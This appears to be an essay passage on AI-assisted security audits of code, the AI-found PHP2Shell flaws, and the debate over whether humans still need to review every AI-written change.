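An audit can find a vulnerability that every earlier check missed, and it can use a newer model than the one that reviewed the original change. Audits shorten the time flaws stay in the code, which raises the removal rate in the formula for live defects.

Suppose vulnerabilities that escape review last 20 months on average, and a project starts auditing its code every three months. The first audit after a flaw is introduced will come 1.5 months later on average. If each audit has an independent 70% chance of finding the flaw, the average lifetime falls to about 2.8 months, plus the time needed to fix it. If every audit misses the same 30% of flaws, those will still last 20 months, and the overall average will be about seven months. Changing the model or the instructions between audits could therefore help more than repeating the same audit.

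Airbnb's results suggest that 70% is possible, since Sonnet 4.6 found 71.4% of known flaws in merged code. But its auditors started from a list of files, and a search through an entire codebase might find fewer. Models also differ in which flaws they find. GPT-5.5 read one file three times and reported nothing each time, although the file used an unsafe loader for YAML, a text format for data. Sonnet 4.6 reliably found this flaw, which resembles the one in Kimi K3's archive importer.

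Audits have recently uncovered very old flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., May 2026) describes one that the security company Calif found with the help of AI. The flaw, in a function that turns stored text back into program objects, had been there since PHP 5.1.

On October 21, the PHP project fixed two more flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. An attacker could combine them to run code on a server without logging in (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). OpenAI said Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws*). *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) instead credits AI with finding both, and reports OpenAI's view that AI found the problem before attackers did.

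Cross describes the bug as a decade old, citing researchers at the security company Wiz. If that is right, people introduced it long before coding agents existed, and neither the original review nor ten years of use had led to a fix. The AI-assisted audits kept the flaw from lasting longer. Running the same kind of audit a few weeks after a merge could find an AI-introduced flaw before it spreads widely.

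Finding a flaw after release causes problems that catching it in review would have avoided. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before the fixes came out. Every site owner then had to update PHP, and updating WordPress wasn't enough. The Wiz researchers said AI had made it much easier to turn the old bug into a working attack. Attackers can use similar models to audit public code, so a project gains most from an audit if it can fix the flaws quickly.

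### Whether people still need to review every change

The case for dropping routine human review rests on how long it takes and how much people miss. Opus 5.5 took an average of 1.4 minutes to review each change in SecPRBench, a benchmark built by Yang and colleagues. A person reviewing 200 lines an hour would need about 52 minutes for the median change, which had 173 changed lines. Experiments by Braz and colleagues showed that people also miss many vulnerabilities, even textbook ones. If a team already approves changes at a glance, human approval may add little except delay.

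Some developers, such as Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, have largely moved in this direction. GitHub now lets administrators choose whether Copilot can give the only required approval.

Others want a person to remain responsible for every change, as the LLVM and Linux kernel rules require. Anthropic also leaves approval to people. After the PHP fixes, experts quoted by EconoTimes, via Anadolu Agency, stressed that AI-assisted defence needs human judgement.

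One reason to keep human review is that code doesn't always show what it is meant to do. A reviewer may know that vacation records are private even if nobody told the agent. The argument in *The Specification as Quality Gate* suggests writing such rules down before the agent starts and turning them into tests. Those tests could replace some reading of code, provided somebody knows the rules well enough to write them all down.

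People also judge whether a change fits the project's design. An AI reviewer can point out duplicated code or a clumsy structure, but it may not know that the team plans to replace that part of the program next month. Teams could settle many design questions before an agent writes any code and leave only unexpected choices for review.

The understanding people gain from reviewing code is harder to replace. If nobody reads an agent's changes, the comprehension debt that Agarwal and colleagues describe will probably grow, and people will be less prepared when an AI tool can't diagnose a failure. But a reviewer who skims and approves doesn't learn much either. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would check understanding more directly than counting approvals does.

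A company can make a named person responsible for everything an agent merges, even if nobody reads the code. But that person can do little to prevent harm without a way to judge the changes. Someone who signs off hundreds of unread changes is accountable mainly after something goes wrong.

Researchers can test whether AI reviewers could replace people in searching for vulnerabilities. SecPRBench and the Airbnb tests contain only flaws that reached merged code. Researchers could also give AI reviewers changes in which people caught a flaw before the merge, such as those in the 516 reviews in the Chromium OS study. If AI reviewers caught nearly all of those flaws as well, people could spend much less time searching for vulnerabilities and more on intent and design. If they missed many, dropping human review would let through flaws that people now stop.
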